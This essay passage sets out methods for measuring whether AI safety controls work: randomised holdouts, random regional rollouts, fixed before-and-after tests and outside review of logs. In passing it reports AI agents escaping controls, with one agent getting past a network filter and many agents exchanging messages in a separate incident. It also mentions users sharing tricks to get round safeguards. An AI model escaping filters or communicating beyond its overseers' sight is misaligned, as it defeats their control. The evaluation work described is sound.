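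A pause also reduces opportunities for an incident. While Anthropic's external cybersecurity evaluations are suspended, no model can break out of one, so the absence of such incidents during the pause cannot show whether new controls will work when the evaluations resume. To judge the controls, an evaluator needs to compare the number of incidents per hour of agent activity before the pause and after the restart.

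Later events are just as hard to interpret. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September, after OpenAI had resumed training, one of its agents got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The incident shows that the controls were incomplete, but they may still have had some effect, because OpenAI might not have noticed or announced such a minor escape before July.

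A third laboratory would be a better control only if it had changed nothing, but any laboratory that read about these incidents had a reason to tighten its own safety measures.

### What a developer can do instead

#### Keep the old version for a random group of users

In a randomised holdout, the developer applies the safeguard to most users but temporarily withholds it from a group chosen by lottery. Both groups use the same service in the same weeks, so a unit-level shock such as a holiday or a news story affects them alike. The developer can also use the same model for both groups, so that only the safeguard differs.

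Change.org ran a test of this general kind between March and September 2023, giving the writing tool to some users and not to others while it experimented with the instructions behind the tool. Corpus and colleagues had to leave those 27 weeks out of their study. If Change.org assigned access at random and kept the records, it has better evidence than the published study, at least on the versions it was testing.

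Holdouts for rare harms have to be large. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of users each week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the old version responds badly to one in ten of these users, or 15 in every 100,000 users. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent fall in bad responses in one week, the developer would need about 2.4 million users in each group. This is feasible for a service with hundreds of millions of users but not for a small one.

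Withholding a safeguard is hard to justify when the developer already has good evidence that it works. A short holdout is easier to defend during a gradual release, when some users would have to wait anyway. Users in one group can also affect users in the other. For example, if people in the holdout post a working trick for extracting dangerous answers, people with the safeguard may try it too.

#### Release by region, in random order

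When a developer cannot treat users separately, it can release the safeguard in some countries before others. Change.org did this with its writing tool, but there is no sign that it chose the countries at random. Even if it had randomly picked one of the four countries to wait, the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/4. If five of ten countries were randomly picked to wait, there would be 252 possible draws, so the p-value could be as low as about 0.004.

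The developer should keep the rest of the product the same in every country until all of them have the safeguard. It also needs to check for leakage, since some users quickly looked for ways to appear to be in another country after the Italian ban.

#### Run the same test before and after

Testing on a fixed set of conversations is inexpensive and does not expose anyone to harm. OpenAI compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 this way. To separate the safeguard's effect from the model's, the developer can use the same scorer to test the old and new models, each with and without the safeguard. This requires keeping the old model available.

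The test cases should be a random sample of relevant conversations, or at least should not be chosen because the old model failed on them. Someone outside the training team should keep some of the cases secret. OpenAI uses the same detailed guides to teach its models and to track their performance, so a model could improve on the points those guides cover without improving much on anything else.

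A fixed test also misses changes in what users do. If users find a new way around a filter in the month after its release, harm in real use will rise but the test score will stay the same.

#### Let outsiders examine the logs

With access to a company's records, an outside reviewer can correct for changes in what the company notices and reports. The reviewer can draw a random sample of conversations from before and after the safety measure was introduced, hide the dates, and apply one definition of harm to all of them. The records also include the number of conversations or hours of agent activity.

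Kreitmeir and Raschky could study the Italian ban without any company's permission because GitHub publishes a record of public activity on its site. In August 2026, the research organisation METR published an independent investigation of the incident at Hugging Face. It reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, a level of detail that requires records of what the agents did. But METR was investigating a single incident, and a comparison of safety controls would need the same access to records from many ordinary weeks.

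A laboratory restarting its training after a pause could combine this access with random assignment. If it has 20 comparable training environments, it could reopen ten, chosen at random, with new controls and the other ten with the existing controls, provided that the existing controls are safe enough to use. Serious incidents would still be too rare to compare, so the reviewers would have to count lesser events, such as attempts to reach a blocked website. The new controls should not change what share of those attempts the logs record.
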